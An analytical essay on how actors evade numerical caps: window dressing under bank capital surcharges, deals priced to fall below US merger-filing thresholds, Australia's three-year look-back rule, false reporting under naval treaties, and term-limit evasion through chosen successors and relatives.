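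Since then, no treaty has limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. On the day of the expiry, President Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia was keeping to the central limits "for now". *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But when reporters asked the White House press secretary whether the two sides had a temporary agreement to observe the limits, she answered "Not to my knowledge", according to TWZ, a defense news site.

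The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable for the dialogue. Trump said that morning that China would stop its nuclear buildup only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons.

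### Capital surcharges on the largest banks

Arms treaties set ceilings, but bank regulators use a softer method for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy. A G-SIB may be any size, but it must hold more capital as its measured importance grows. Capital is money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses, and it usually costs banks more than borrowing. This extra capital requirement, or surcharge, is therefore a graduated charge on size and importance, and the nearest thing in law to a soft penalty.

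The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, designed the method. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, describe the version in force during the years they studied. It used twelve indicators in five categories, each with a weight of 20 percent:

- the bank's size;
- its business across borders;
- its links with other financial firms;
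- the complexity of its holdings;
- how hard its services would be to replace.

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for about 80 large banks. The weighted average of these shares is the bank's score, expressed in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with 2 percent of the total on every indicator scores 200. The score determines the bank's "bucket", which determines its surcharge.

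| Score in basis points | Extra capital, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | None |
| 130–229 | 1.0 |
| 230–329 | 1.5 |
| 330–429 | 2.0 |
| 430–529 | 2.5 |
| 530–629 | 3.5 |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counted at a higher value.

Ten of the twelve indicators, with 87 percent of the weight, used figures from the last day of the bank's financial year. A bank could therefore lower its score by shrinking its positions briefly at year-end, which accountants call window dressing. Suppose a bank has 2.4 percent of the total on every indicator, for a score of 240. If it cuts the ten year-end amounts by 6 percent in late December, its score falls to about 228 and it drops into the lowest bucket. With €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €2.5 billion less capital for the year, and it can rebuild its positions in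 January.

Garcia and colleagues looked for such dips in supervisory data on 166 European Union banks from the end of 2014 to early 2020. They used banks' quarterly reports to estimate scores for September and March, then compared these with the official year-end scores. Without the year-end drop, up to 13 banks would have faced a higher requirement at least once. Three of them would have joined the G-SIB list, and ten would have moved to a higher bucket. Several banks dipped into a lower bucket year after year and then expanded again in the next quarter. The drops saved the 13 banks an estimated total of more than €31 billion of capital a year.

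Many banks shrink a little in December for other reasons, such as taxes that depend on year-end size or customers who want cash. Garcia and colleagues therefore compared groups of banks. Scores fell by about 5 basis points at an average bank in the sample, by another 4 at banks large enough to report data for the assessment, and by a further 12 at G-SIBs. Some G-SIBs cut their scores by more than 70 basis points, and each bucket is 100 basis points wide.

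G-SIBs with less capital to spare had more to gain from a lower score, and they shrank more than others. Some G-SIBs faced a national surcharge at least as high as the global one, so a lower global score would not have reduced the capital they had to hold. These banks behaved like ordinary reporting banks. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) likewise found larger year-end cuts at banks with stronger incentives to make them.

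The size of the effect is less certain, because a bank's score depends on what other banks do, and Garcia and colleagues had no quarterly figures for banks outside the EU. When they assumed that the worldwide totals also fell by 15 percent at year-end, and estimated the year-end scores in the same way as the others, the number of banks that changed bucket fell from nine to five. But banks also shrink at the end of other quarters, so comparing quarter-ends may understate the December drop.

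American banks show a similar pattern. Staff economists at the Federal Reserve found that, at year-end, US G-SIBs reduced their over-the-counter derivatives (contracts traded privately rather than on an exchange) more than other US banks did. Discussing that work, Garcia and colleagues note that the difference has grown since the surcharge began. The Basel Committee's research attributed about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*. Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, disputed that the Committee had robust evidence of the practice.

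### Averaging over the year

The usual remedy is to average a bank's figures over the year. A bank that cuts its derivatives by 20 percent for the last five business days of December lowers its year-end figure by 20 percent, but its daily average over 250 business days by only 0.4 percent. An earlier study by Allen and Saunders, which Garcia and colleagues cite, found that moving toward quarterly averages removed much of the window dressing in American banks' capital ratios.

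In March 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed basing the surcharge on averages. Banks would report daily averages for derivatives, trading securities, and assets and liabilities within the financial system, all of which they can adjust quickly. For cross-border claims and assets that are hard to sell or value, they would report monthly averages, which cost less to produce. A bank could still lower a monthly average by shrinking at every month-end, but the Fed chose monthly averages partly for items that banks can't easily move for a day.

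The Fed's proposal would also narrow the steps between surcharge buckets from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The wider steps give a bank just above a line a large reward for a small cut. Smaller steps reduce that reward, but more banks would then be close to a line.

The Fed would also change the measure itself in two ways. US G-SIBs calculate a second score from dollar amounts instead of worldwide shares, and must meet whichever capital surcharge is higher. Inflation and economic growth raise the dollar score even if a bank's relative importance stays the same. Between late 2019 and late 2024, the combined dollar scores of the eight US G-SIBs rose by 18 percent, while their combined share-based scores fell by 3 percent. The Fed would make a one-time change, dividing most of the dollar score's coefficients by 1.2, and then adjust the score for economic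 growth each year. The dollar score also includes short-term borrowing from financial markets, divided by risk-weighted assets, so a bank can lower this part of its score by adding risky assets while borrowing the same amount. The Fed would stop dividing by risk-weighted assets.

None of this was in force at the start of December 2026. The comment period ended in June, and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on December 1 that the Fed was preparing to finalize the rule. The international method has been slower to change. The Basel Committee proposed reforms in 2024 but still used year-end figures for its 2025 assessment.

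### Telling substitution from false reporting and timing

Suppose an inspector could measure an actor's capped holdings on any day of the year. Under substitution, the inspector's figure would always match the declared one, because the actor's extra power comes from things the cap doesn't count. Under false reporting, the two figures would differ. Under window dressing, they would match on the reporting date, but the inspector would find larger holdings in other months.

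Each needs a different fix. Regulators can address substitution by changing what they count, as the London treaty did with cruisers, and they can address false reporting by checking the figures. Averaging helps only with timing. Under SALT I, averaging the number of launchers over the year would have missed the growth in warheads, just as a single count did.

The naval powers used false reports as well as substitution. Japan declared its Myōkō-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they weighed closer to 11,000, partly because of poor weight control during construction, and Japan did not correct the figure. Germany gave the *Deutschland* and its two sister ships an official weight of 10,000 tons, although the *Deutschland* weighed about 10,600 and the *Admiral Graf Spee* more than 12,000. Japan also declared its Mogami class at 8,500 tons, about 1,000 less than the design weight. Its choice of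 guns for that class was lawful, so a better definition of a heavy cruiser could have addressed the guns but not the false weight.

Japan's support ships are harder to classify. The London treaty exempted ships not built for fighting if they met certain conditions, including having no deck for landing aircraft. In the 1930s Japan built several submarine tenders and seaplane carriers that its shipyards could quickly turn into aircraft carriers. Japan added flight decks to two of the tenders only after it had left the treaties, and they became the carriers *Zuihō* and *Shōhō* between 1940 and 1942. The ships gave Japan little carrier strength while the limits applied, but they shortened the time it needed to exceed those limits afterward.

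New START left a similar reserve. It limited deployed warheads but not those in storage, and some American and Russian missiles can carry more warheads than were mounted on them. Either country could comply by moving warheads from missiles into storage. Since February 2026, no treaty has required either country to leave them there.

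## Merger thresholds and the accumulation of small acquisitions

The American merger threshold applies to each purchase separately, whereas the naval treaties and the bank surcharge applied to an actor's total holdings of a certain kind. A company can stay below the threshold by agreeing on a lower price for a single deal, or by buying many small companies instead of one large one. Lawyers call small purchases "creeping acquisitions" when each escapes review but together they give the company a large position.

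### The US filing duty

Before 1976, American companies did not have to tell the government about a merger in advance. Some merged quietly and then drew out the lawsuit, because courts have great trouble separating businesses that have combined. The government's case against El Paso Natural Gas, which had bought its only potential rival in one market, lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times, according to Stapp's *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019). Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which created the duty to notify the government and wait before merging.

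Companies must report a deal valued between the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million and $535.5 million only if one side has roughly $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other $26.8 million, under the Federal Trade Commission's current figures. The waiting period is 30 days, according to Aggarwal and Baxamusa's *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, but it gets longer if the reviewing agency asks for more information. The agency can then let the deal proceed, negotiate conditions or try to block it. In 2020 companies reported 1,637 mergers, and the agencies investigated 169 of them.

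The company-size test relies largely on balance-sheet assets, which leave out patents, data and brands that a company developed itself. Research by Kepler, McClure and Stewart, described by Chicago Booth, found that hundreds of sizable acquisitions escape notice each year for this reason.

A merger that is exempt from filing can still be illegal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers of any size that may substantially lessen competition, and the government can challenge a merger after it closes. But the antitrust agencies first have to find out about the deal and decide that undoing it is worth the effort.

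### What happened when the threshold rose in 2001

In February 2001 the deal-size threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used the change to test whether the filing duty had been deterring mergers. Because merger activity also rises and falls with the economy, the paper compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, it also compared mergers between competitors, defined as companies in the same industry category, with all other mergers. The sample covered more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011.

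Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann's online appendix (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers between competitors a year, in a sample that averaged about 3,180 mergers of all kinds. Over ten years, the companies bought in these extra mergers had combined annual revenue of roughly $50 billion to $61 billion. The estimates barely changed when Wollmann dropped all deals above $150 million, or all software companies.

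Every newly exempt buyer saved a $45,000 filing fee, some legal work and a month's wait. If those savings had caused the rise in mergers between competitors, mergers between companies that did not compete should have risen about as much. Buyers of competitors gained more from the exemption because an antitrust agency was most likely to challenge their deals.

### Whether the extra mergers did harm

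An increase in mergers between competitors does not prove that customers suffered. Stapp argued that Wollmann's data could not be used to tell harmful mergers from useful ones, a limit Wollmann had also acknowledged. Some companies may have avoided harmless mergers before 2001 because they feared an agency would wrongly challenge them.

The industry categories were also much wider than real markets. Stapp cited Werden and Froeb's research on 80 cartel indictments, which found that the industry category was at least 100 times the size of the affected market in 52 cases. Two companies in the same category may be hundreds of miles apart and share no customers. The agencies also blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, too few to tell whether the change had affected the number blocked.

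Later studies measured effects on customers and investment more directly. Wollmann found that dialysis patients had worse outcomes after unreported purchases. *Mergers that Matter* (Feng, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) studied purchases of patented, branded drugs from 2007 to 2019. When companies bought competing drugs in deals below the disclosure threshold, net prices rose by an average of 60 percent. After deals above the threshold, the increase was small and statistically insignificant.

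Aggarwal and Baxamusa compared mergers between publicly traded companies just above and just below the reporting threshold. The combined companies cut research, patenting and investment more after unreported mergers than after reported ones. After unreported mergers, competitors also invested less, yet their profits and share prices rose. If the mergers had made the buyers more efficient, competitors should have lost business to them. The cuts were also deeper when an unreported merger came before the buyer's first reported one than when it came afterward. This fits the idea that a company behaves more carefully once the agencies have examined it.

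A newer study of the 2001 change, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, found that the industries with the most newly exempt deals shifted toward same-industry deals and repeat buyers, but the response differed sharply between goods and services. These studies make it hard to believe that the exempt mergers were generally harmless. But the strongest evidence on price and quality comes from a few industries, and the size of the harm elsewhere is uncertain.

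### Pricing one deal to fit under the threshold

Wollmann did not test whether companies lowered their prices to get under the new threshold. Companies like round numbers, and 293 deals in the data were worth exactly $50 million, compared with 12 between $49.75 million and $49.95 million. That clustering made it hard to detect other effects near the threshold. Wollmann also noted that the Act explicitly forbids manipulating a deal's value to avoid filing.

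*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) reports about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the merger threshold between 2001 and 2019, a sign that companies size deals to stay under it. The threshold has risen with the economy since 2005, reaching $90 million by 2019, and the cluster of deals moved with it each year. A preference for round numbers would not explain that movement.

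They also ran two placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Hotel and real estate deals are always exempt from filing, so buyers have no reason to stay below the threshold, and these deals did not cluster there. Deals also did not cluster below the following year's threshold, according to the researchers' summary on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog.

A buyer can lower the stated price and compensate the seller in other ways. Suppose an owner wants $140 million for a company in 2026. The buyer offers $130 million in cash, gives the chief executive a well-paid job, and extends the insurance that protects the company's directors against lawsuits. It also agrees not to claim damages for broken promises about the business unless its losses exceed a high minimum. The deal may now be worth $140 million to the sellers, but its stated value is $3.9 million below the threshold.

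Another method is an earnout, a payment that the seller receives later if the business does well. The amount isn't known in advance, so the buyer has some discretion in valuing it. Kepler and colleagues found that deals just below the threshold included earnouts and the other terms more often, and had lower premiums over the target's estimated value. These terms also have ordinary commercial uses, so finding them in one contract would not prove that the parties were avoiding review.

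Aggarwal and Baxamusa's results support this explanation. They found no cluster below the threshold among acquisitions of publicly traded companies. Such a company already has a market price, and its shareholders vote on the sale, so a buyer has less room to trade a lower price for benefits to managers.

Kepler and colleagues also looked for effects on competition and found that when a deal just below the threshold joined two direct competitors, other companies in the industry saw larger gains in their share prices. Investors may have expected product prices to rise across the industry, but they may also have expected more takeovers. More direct evidence comes from average monthly retail prices, which rose sharply after such deals for products that the buyer's rivals also sold, compared with other products.

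### Ten purchases that never require a filing

Regulators need different remedies for understating the value of one deal and for accumulating many small ones. They can counter an understated price by counting earnouts and side benefits in full, or by applying an anti-avoidance rule, which disregards the form of an arrangement made to escape a duty. Neither would help against purchases whose true prices are far below the threshold. Those require a look-back rule, which adds earlier transactions to the current one. But a look-back rule would not catch a company that makes a single $140 million purchase and reports it as $130 million.

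Suppose a company with no veterinary clinics in a region buys ten local firms there within two years, each from a different owner. Each firm costs $20 million, has annual revenue of $8 million and holds 6 percent of the regional market.

| Purchase | Total spent | Buyer's market share afterward | Points this purchase adds to the HHI | US filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $20 million | 6% | 0 | None |
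| 3rd | $60 million | 18% | 144 | None |
| 6th | $120 million | 36% | 360 | None |
| 7th | $140 million | 42% | 432 | None |
| 10th | $200 million | 60% | 648 | None |

The total passes $133.9 million with the seventh purchase, but each deal is far below that amount. If one owner had sold all ten firms together for $200 million, the buyer would have had to file, provided both sides met the company-size test. The US rules add together successive stakes in the same company, so a buyer can't avoid filing by purchasing its shares in installments, but they don't add together purchases of separate companies from separate owners.

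From the sixth purchase on, each deal would give the buyer more than 30 percent of the market and add well over 100 points to the HHI, so the agencies would presume it illegal under their guidelines. They could sue over any of these deals, but no filing would alert them to it.

### Australia's three-year look-back rule

Until 2026, Australia encouraged companies to report mergers but did not require it, as Pinsent Masons' *Navigating Australia's new mandatory merger control regime* explains. Since January 1, 2026, companies must notify the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) of deals above certain sizes and wait for its approval. Unlike the American threshold, the Australian ones include a total for recent purchases. The amounts in the table come from the ACCC's *About thresholds and exemptions*. All amounts in the table and the rest of this section are in Australian dollars.

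| Buyer | A single purchase requires notice if | A series of purchases requires notice if |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and target together have Australian revenue of at least $200 million | The target's revenue is at least $50 million, or the deal is worth at least $250 million worldwide | Revenue acquired over three years is at least $50 million |
| Buyer's group has Australian revenue of at least $500 million | The target's revenue is at least $10 million | Revenue acquired over three years is at least $10 million |

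The three-year total includes the present purchase and counts only businesses that mainly deal in the same or substitutable goods or services. The Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Notification of Acquisitions) Determination 2025* (2025) tells companies to ignore geography when they calculate this total, so a veterinary clinic in Perth counts with one in Sydney. Companies therefore don't have to define a local market to find out whether they must file, but the rule also brings in deals between businesses that are too far apart to compete.

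Purchases by companies connected with the buyer count too. The total uses each earlier target's revenue at the time the buyer signed the contract, so the target's later growth doesn't affect it.

Several kinds of earlier purchase do not count:

- businesses with Australian revenue below $2 million, and some assets worth less than that;
- deals that the buyer notified under one of the other tests;
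- assets that the buyer has since sold, and shares that do not give it control;
- businesses with no connection to Australia.

In December, the government added the exclusions for sold assets and shares without control, so they are not in the Australian Treasury's *Merger reform thresholds summary* (2025), which dates from September. According to Downes, McMahon and Chowdhury in *Merger reforms*, the reason is that a company can't use a business it no longer controls to affect competition. A purchase that needed notice only because of the look-back rule stays in the total, so a buyer can't reset the count by filing once.

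### The same ten purchases in Australia

Now suppose the ten veterinary firms are in Australia, each with annual revenue of $8 million. The result depends on how large the buyer is and how quickly it buys them.

| Buyer's revenue before the first purchase | Purchases | Which ones require notice |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | Ten within two years | 2nd to 10th |
| $250 million | Ten within two years | 7th to 10th |
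| $250 million | One every eight months | None |
| $100 million | Ten within two years | None |
| $600 million | Ten within two years, but each firm's revenue is $1.9 million | None |

The $600 million buyer reaches the $10 million limit with its second purchase, which brings the acquired firms' combined revenue to $16 million. The $250 million buyer faces the $50 million limit, so it can buy six firms with combined revenue of $48 million and reach 36 percent of the regional market before it must notify anyone. When it notifies the ACCC of the seventh purchase, the ACCC can consider the combined effect of the earlier ones.

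If the $250 million buyer waits eight months between purchases, it makes at most five in any three-year period, with combined revenue of $40 million, and completes all ten in six years without giving notice. The $600 million buyer would exceed the limit with two purchases within three years, so it would need more than 27 years to complete all ten without notice.

The $100 million buyer stays outside the rule because its revenue after ten purchases is only $180 million, even though it could hold 60 percent of the regional market. The $2 million floor exempts a purchase however large the buyer is. Ten firms with revenue of $1.9 million each would add $19 million, nearly twice the limit for the largest buyers, yet none of them would count toward it. Without a floor, large companies would have to notify many trivial purchases, but some local markets consist mostly of businesses this small.

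Purchases of separate assets, such as equipment without the business that uses it, also generally fall outside the look-back rule, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of ACCC guidance. Since April 2026 these purchases have had their own thresholds, but they start at $50 million and apply to each deal separately. Companies can also dispute which goods or services are "substitutable", and Chambers warns that the ACCC's guidance leaves substantial room for judgment about this. As in the United States, a purchase that needs no notice can still be illegal if it substantially lessens competition.

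Australia has stricter rules for its two largest supermarket chains, Coles and Woolworths. They must notify the ACCC of every purchase of a supermarket business, whatever its size, and of most acquisitions of land above a certain area. This removes the advantage of buying slowly or in small pieces. The rule is practical because it applies to two named companies in one industry, which the ACCC already knows it wants to watch. The first deal the ACCC blocked under the new system was Coles' plan to lease a vacant site in the remote town of Kalgoorlie. Gilbert + Tobin observe that companies were unlikely to notify such deals under the old voluntary system. Coles has challenged the decision.

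### First results in Australia

In the year to June 2026, companies filed 158 merger notifications with the ACCC, including 13 voluntary ones filed before notification became mandatory, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC publishes FY25/26 data on the new merger control regime*. They also applied for 286 waivers, which let the ACCC quickly clear deals that plainly raise no concern. The ACCC approved 115 of the notified deals after a first review and sent six to a longer second one. These totals combine all the tests, so they don't show how many deals the look-back rule caught.

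*Australia's new merger control regime* (2026), a review by the law firm Corrs, estimated that the ACCC would receive about 700 merger filings in 2026, compared with the 300 to 500 that the Treasury had expected. By May, around 60 percent were waiver applications, which Corrs took as evidence that the rules catch too many harmless deals. But a low threshold is bound to catch some, and the median waiver took only 13 business days. Misjudging the rules is also a legal risk for companies, because a deal that they should have notified but did not is automatically void. The government has proposed letting such deals stand unless the ACCC asks a court to set them aside.

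The ACCC first announced that it was considering a buyer's earlier purchases together in a case that resembles the invented one above. Vets Central, a veterinary group, wanted to buy Hills Veterinary Centre. It had bought another clinic within 10 kilometers of Hills in July 2023, and it owned a further clinic nearby. The ACCC had granted eight of the group's nine waiver applications under the new system but refused the one for Hills. Vets Central then notified the deal in July 2026, just under three years after the 2023 purchase. On August 18 the ACCC moved it to the longer review, which was still under way when Gilbert + Tobin described the case.

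## Power held through other people: chosen successors, relatives and front landowners

Australia's look-back rule counts purchases by companies connected with the buyer, because otherwise a buyer could split its purchases among several companies. Presidents and landowners have used other people in much the same way. A president who has reached a term limit can back a successor who takes orders, and a landowner with more land than the limit allows can register some of it in a servant's name. The successor and the servant are fronts, meaning that they formally hold something that a patron controls or benefits from.

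A front helps a patron get around a cap only if the law doesn't count the front's holding as the patron's and the front does what the patron wants. The first condition is often easy to meet, since many caps count only what a person holds in their own name. The second is less certain, because the front now has the legal rights and may prefer to use them independently.

### Putin and Medvedev

The Russian constitution barred a president from serving more than two consecutive terms, but allowed a former president to run again after a gap. Vladimir Putin won the elections of 2000 and 2004, so he had to leave office in 2008. He and Dmitry Medvedev then exchanged offices twice:

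1. In December 2007 Putin endorsed Medvedev, a deputy prime minister who had never held elected office.
2. Medvedev won the election in March 2008. He took office in May and made Putin prime minister the next day.
3. In December 2008 Medvedev signed a constitutional amendment that lengthened presidential terms from four years to six, beginning with the next president.
4. In September 2011 the two men announced that they would trade places. Putin won the presidency in March 2012 and made Medvedev prime minister.

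Medvedev could legally have dismissed Putin at any time in those four years. But Putin led the party that held more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house of parliament, and many senior security officials owed their careers to him. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, by Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, says Medvedev owed the presidency to Putin's endorsement. It cites observers who thought Putin directed Russia's response to both the 2008 war in Georgia and the financial crisis.

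The right to return probably helped too, since officials who expected Putin back in 2012 had good reason to keep obeying him. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that presidents are more likely to respect a ban on consecutive terms than a permanent ban, because they can hope to come back. They also expect the time between a president's terms to let rival political forces grow. Putin left the presidency on time, but no rival grew strong enough to stop his return.

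### Successors who failed or turned on their patrons

Versteeg and colleagues found six presidents since 2000 who relied mainly on a placeholder, and the strategy worked for only two of them. They counted a successor as a placeholder only if the person was widely seen as easy to control, for example because they were a novice or a close relative.

The two successes they describe are in Russia and Azerbaijan. The Azerbaijani case is a weak test of whether a successor obeys his predecessor, because Heydar Aliyev was already gravely ill when his son Ilham took over as president in October 2003, and Heydar died less than two months later.

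Most of these failures came before the front took office. In Kenya in 2002, President Daniel arap Moi chose Uhuru Kenyatta, a political novice, as the ruling party's candidate. Senior politicians whom Moi had passed over left the party and joined the opposition, which won the election. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe's plan to hand power to his wife, Grace, turned the ruling party against him, and he lost office in 2017. The low success rate is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to install a front than of how fronts behave once they have power.

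Ecuador and Angola are better tests of obedience, because in both countries the chosen successor took office. Rafael Correa left Ecuador's presidency in 2017 after ten years, and Lenín Moreno, his former vice president, won that year's election as his party's candidate. Within months of taking office, Moreno stripped Vice President Jorge Glas, Correa's closest ally in the new government, of his duties. A 2015 amendment would have let Correa run again in 2021, but in February 2018 Moreno held a referendum in which about 64 percent of voters restored the two-term limit, which kept Correa from returning to the presidency.

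José Eduardo dos Santos, who had ruled Angola since 1979, took more precautions. He could legally have served another term, but in 2017 he handed the presidency to his defense minister, João Lourenço. Dos Santos remained head of the ruling party. His daughter Isabel ran the state oil company, and his son José Filomeno ran the sovereign wealth fund. Shortly before dos Santos left office, parliament passed a law restricting the new president's power to replace the heads of the army, police and intelligence services.

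These precautions lasted about a year. In November 2017 Lourenço dismissed Isabel dos Santos and replaced the police chief and the head of military intelligence. He removed José Filomeno in January 2018. That September, Lourenço became head of the party, and Angolan authorities detained José Filomeno in a fraud investigation.

Putin, unlike Correa or dos Santos, kept a powerful government office of his own. He also kept control of the ruling party, which dos Santos managed for only a year. Three cases are too few to show whether the office or the party mattered more, but the Angolan case shows that a patron's relatives and appointees can lose their posts, and a protective law can fail, within months of his giving up the presidency.

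### Wives, divorces and bans on relatives

A patron may trust a relative more than a political ally. In the 1960s Alabama's constitution barred its governor, George Wallace, from serving consecutive terms. He tried to change this in 1965, but opponents in the state senate blocked the amendment. His wife, Lurleen, then ran in 1966, and the couple told voters that George would keep making the decisions. She won easily, and he took an office across the hall from hers as an adviser paid one dollar a year.

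The arrangement ended in May 1968, when Lurleen Wallace died of cancer. Lieutenant Governor Albert Brewer succeeded her, and George Wallace had no legal claim to the job. Wallace won it back in 1970 only after narrowly beating Brewer in a primary runoff.

Some constitutions forbid this kind of succession. Guatemala's allows a president one four-year term and bars the president's relatives from running to succeed them. The ban covers relatives to the fourth degree by blood, which includes first cousins, and to the second degree by marriage. In 2011 the first lady, Sandra Torres, announced that she would run for president and divorce President Álvaro Colom. According to Versteeg and colleagues, the Supreme Court barred her from running because the couple had clearly divorced only to get around the ban. Torres, still divorced, ran legally in 2015 and lost.

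The Guatemalan court could disregard the divorce, but a ban on relatives does not cover a loyal colleague such as Medvedev. Such a ban must also define who counts as a relative. The Philippine constitution of 1987 requires the state to prohibit political dynasties "as may be defined by law". By 2010, Congress, many of whose members came from dynasties, had still not passed a law defining them.

### Term limits and political families in the Philippines

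The same constitution limited members of the House of Representatives and provincial governors to three consecutive three-year terms. A person who reached the limit could run for another office immediately, or for the same office after one term away. In *Political Reform and Elite Persistence*, Querubin (2013) studied whether these limits weakened families' hold on power, using records of 6,920 candidates from 1946 to 2007. He identified relatives mainly by matching family names within a province. This method works better in the Philippines than in most countries because the Spanish governor assigned different surnames to different towns in 1849.

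Families had several ways to keep a seat. In one district of Cebu City, Antonio Cuenco reached the term limit in 1998 and his wife, Nancy, won the seat. She left after one term, and he returned for three more. In Camiguin province, Pedro Romualdo moved from Congress to the governorship in 1998, and his son Jurdin took over his seat. When both reached their limits in 2007, they swapped offices. Relatives succeeded 87 (40 percent) of the 218 House members who reached the limit in the elections from 1995 to 2004.

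These numbers don't show what would have happened without the limit, so Querubin used a difference-in-differences design. He compared politicians in their third term, whom the limit forced out after 1987, with those in their second term, whom it did not. He then subtracted the gap between the same two groups from 1946 to 1972, when the country had no term limits:

$$\text{Effect}=(P_3-P_2)_{\text{after 1987}}-(P_3-P_2)_{\text{1946–1972}}.$$

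Here $P_3$ and $P_2$ are the shares of third-term and second-term politicians who stay in power at the next election. The result depends greatly on what counts as staying in power.

| Who holds power after the next election | Effect on House members, in percentage points | Effect on governors, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same person in the same office | −56 | −64 |
| The same person in the House, the Senate or a governorship | −47 | −23 (not significant) |
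| The person or a relative in the same office | −25 | −36 (not significant) |
| The person or a relative in any of these offices | −15 (not significant) | −5 (not significant) |

The limit did force individuals out of their seats, but most of the effect disappears once relatives and other offices are counted. For House members, it falls from 56 points to 15.

An effect that is not statistically significant may still be large. The 95 percent margin of error on the last figure for governors is about 39 points either way, so the data are consistent with both a large fall in family power and a large rise. In a separate check, Querubin compared politicians who had served for similar numbers of years and found that the limit cut House families' chance of staying in power by a statistically significant 34 points. However, that check also included first-term politicians, who may differ in other ways.

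The long-run results support his conclusion better. When he measured whether the person or a relative ever served again in any of these offices, the estimated effect on House members was an increase of 1 point, with a margin of about 12 points. Families that lost a seat for one term usually returned to office.

The study probably overstates how well the limits worked, for two reasons. Querubin's data leave out mayors and vice governors, so a politician who moved to one of those offices counts as having lost power. The limits also seem to have discouraged strong challengers from running against an incumbent who would soon have to leave. The share of new House members who reached a third term rose from 24 percent before 1972 to 48 percent after 1987. Third-term politicians were therefore probably weaker on average than before, and more likely to have lost the next election even without a limit.

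The study measures whether a family keeps office, but not whether the relative obeys. Nancy Cuenco gave the seat back after one term, which suggests she was holding it for her husband. Jurdin Romualdo, who served three terms and then became governor, may have been an ally or an heir rather than a front.

*Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation* (Labonne, Parsa and Querubin, 2020) found that term limits greatly increased the number of women who became mayors, and that female relatives of departing mayors accounted for the entire increase. A Cato Institute research brief suggests one reason is that term-limited mayors may be too young to have sons old enough to run, so they rely on their wives.

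Political dynasties remained strong long after term limits began. From 2007 to 2016, members of powerful political clans made up 81 percent of governors and 78 percent of House members, according to the Inquirer's *Lifting term limits won't end political dynasties*.

### Amar's alternating presidents

Medvedev and Nancy Cuenco each held an office until its previous holder could return. Akhil Amar, an American constitutional scholar, proposed in 2008 that two US politicians could openly do this for each other. His plan, in Slate's *Clinton-Obama, Obama-Clinton*, relies on the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which lets a president fill a vacant vice presidency with Congress's approval.

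Suppose A wins the presidency with B as vice president. After three years A resigns, and B becomes president and nominates A as vice president. At the next election B runs for president with A as running mate, and they swap again before the end of that term.

| Term | Winner of the presidential election | A's years as president | B's years as president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | A | 3 | 1 |
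| 2013–2017 | B | 1 | 3 |
| 2017–2021 | A | 3 | 1 |
| 2021–2025 | B | 0 | 4 |

Neither partner wins more than two presidential elections. Swapping in the last year also avoids the Twenty-Second Amendment's two-year rule, under which anyone who serves more than two years of someone else's term can be elected president only once. Amar (2010), in *Applications and Implications of the Twenty-fifth Amendment*, noted that if Bill Clinton had resigned before the midpoint of his second term in January 1999, this rule would have been unfair to Vice President Al Gore, who would have lost the chance to win two elections.

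The pair could share power for 16 years. B would be president for nine of them and A for seven, both less than the ten years one person can already serve. They would evade the cap only if the one serving as vice president kept real influence.

Some of the legal objections concern a president who has already won twice. Under the Twelfth Amendment, nobody "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" may be vice president. This causes no difficulty in the first two terms, but late in the third, A would have won two presidential elections and be about to become vice president again. Amar argues that a vice president must meet the same rules on electability as a president, so A could not run for vice president in 2020. The table therefore gives B the whole last term.

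Scholars disagree about how far this bar extends. In *The Twice and Future President Revisited*, Peabody (2016) agrees with the Constitution Annotated that a twice-elected president can still return by succession. Matthew Franck replies that such a person is ineligible for the presidency by any route, and so for the vice presidency. Richard Posner suggested that voters who choose a vice president also conditionally choose a president. Peabody answers that the vice presidency is a separate office with its own duties, such as breaking ties in the Senate.

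Another objection is based on the purpose of the amendment, which Americans adopted after Franklin Roosevelt won four elections. Bruce Ackerman and others argue that clever readings of the text should not defeat a decision to make presidents leave office after two terms. Peabody responds that supporters of the amendment agreed only on general aims, and cites a 1949 poll in which 49 percent of Americans opposed a ban on third terms and 43 percent favored it. But people can oppose a rule while understanding what it would do, so the poll is weak evidence about the amendment's meaning.

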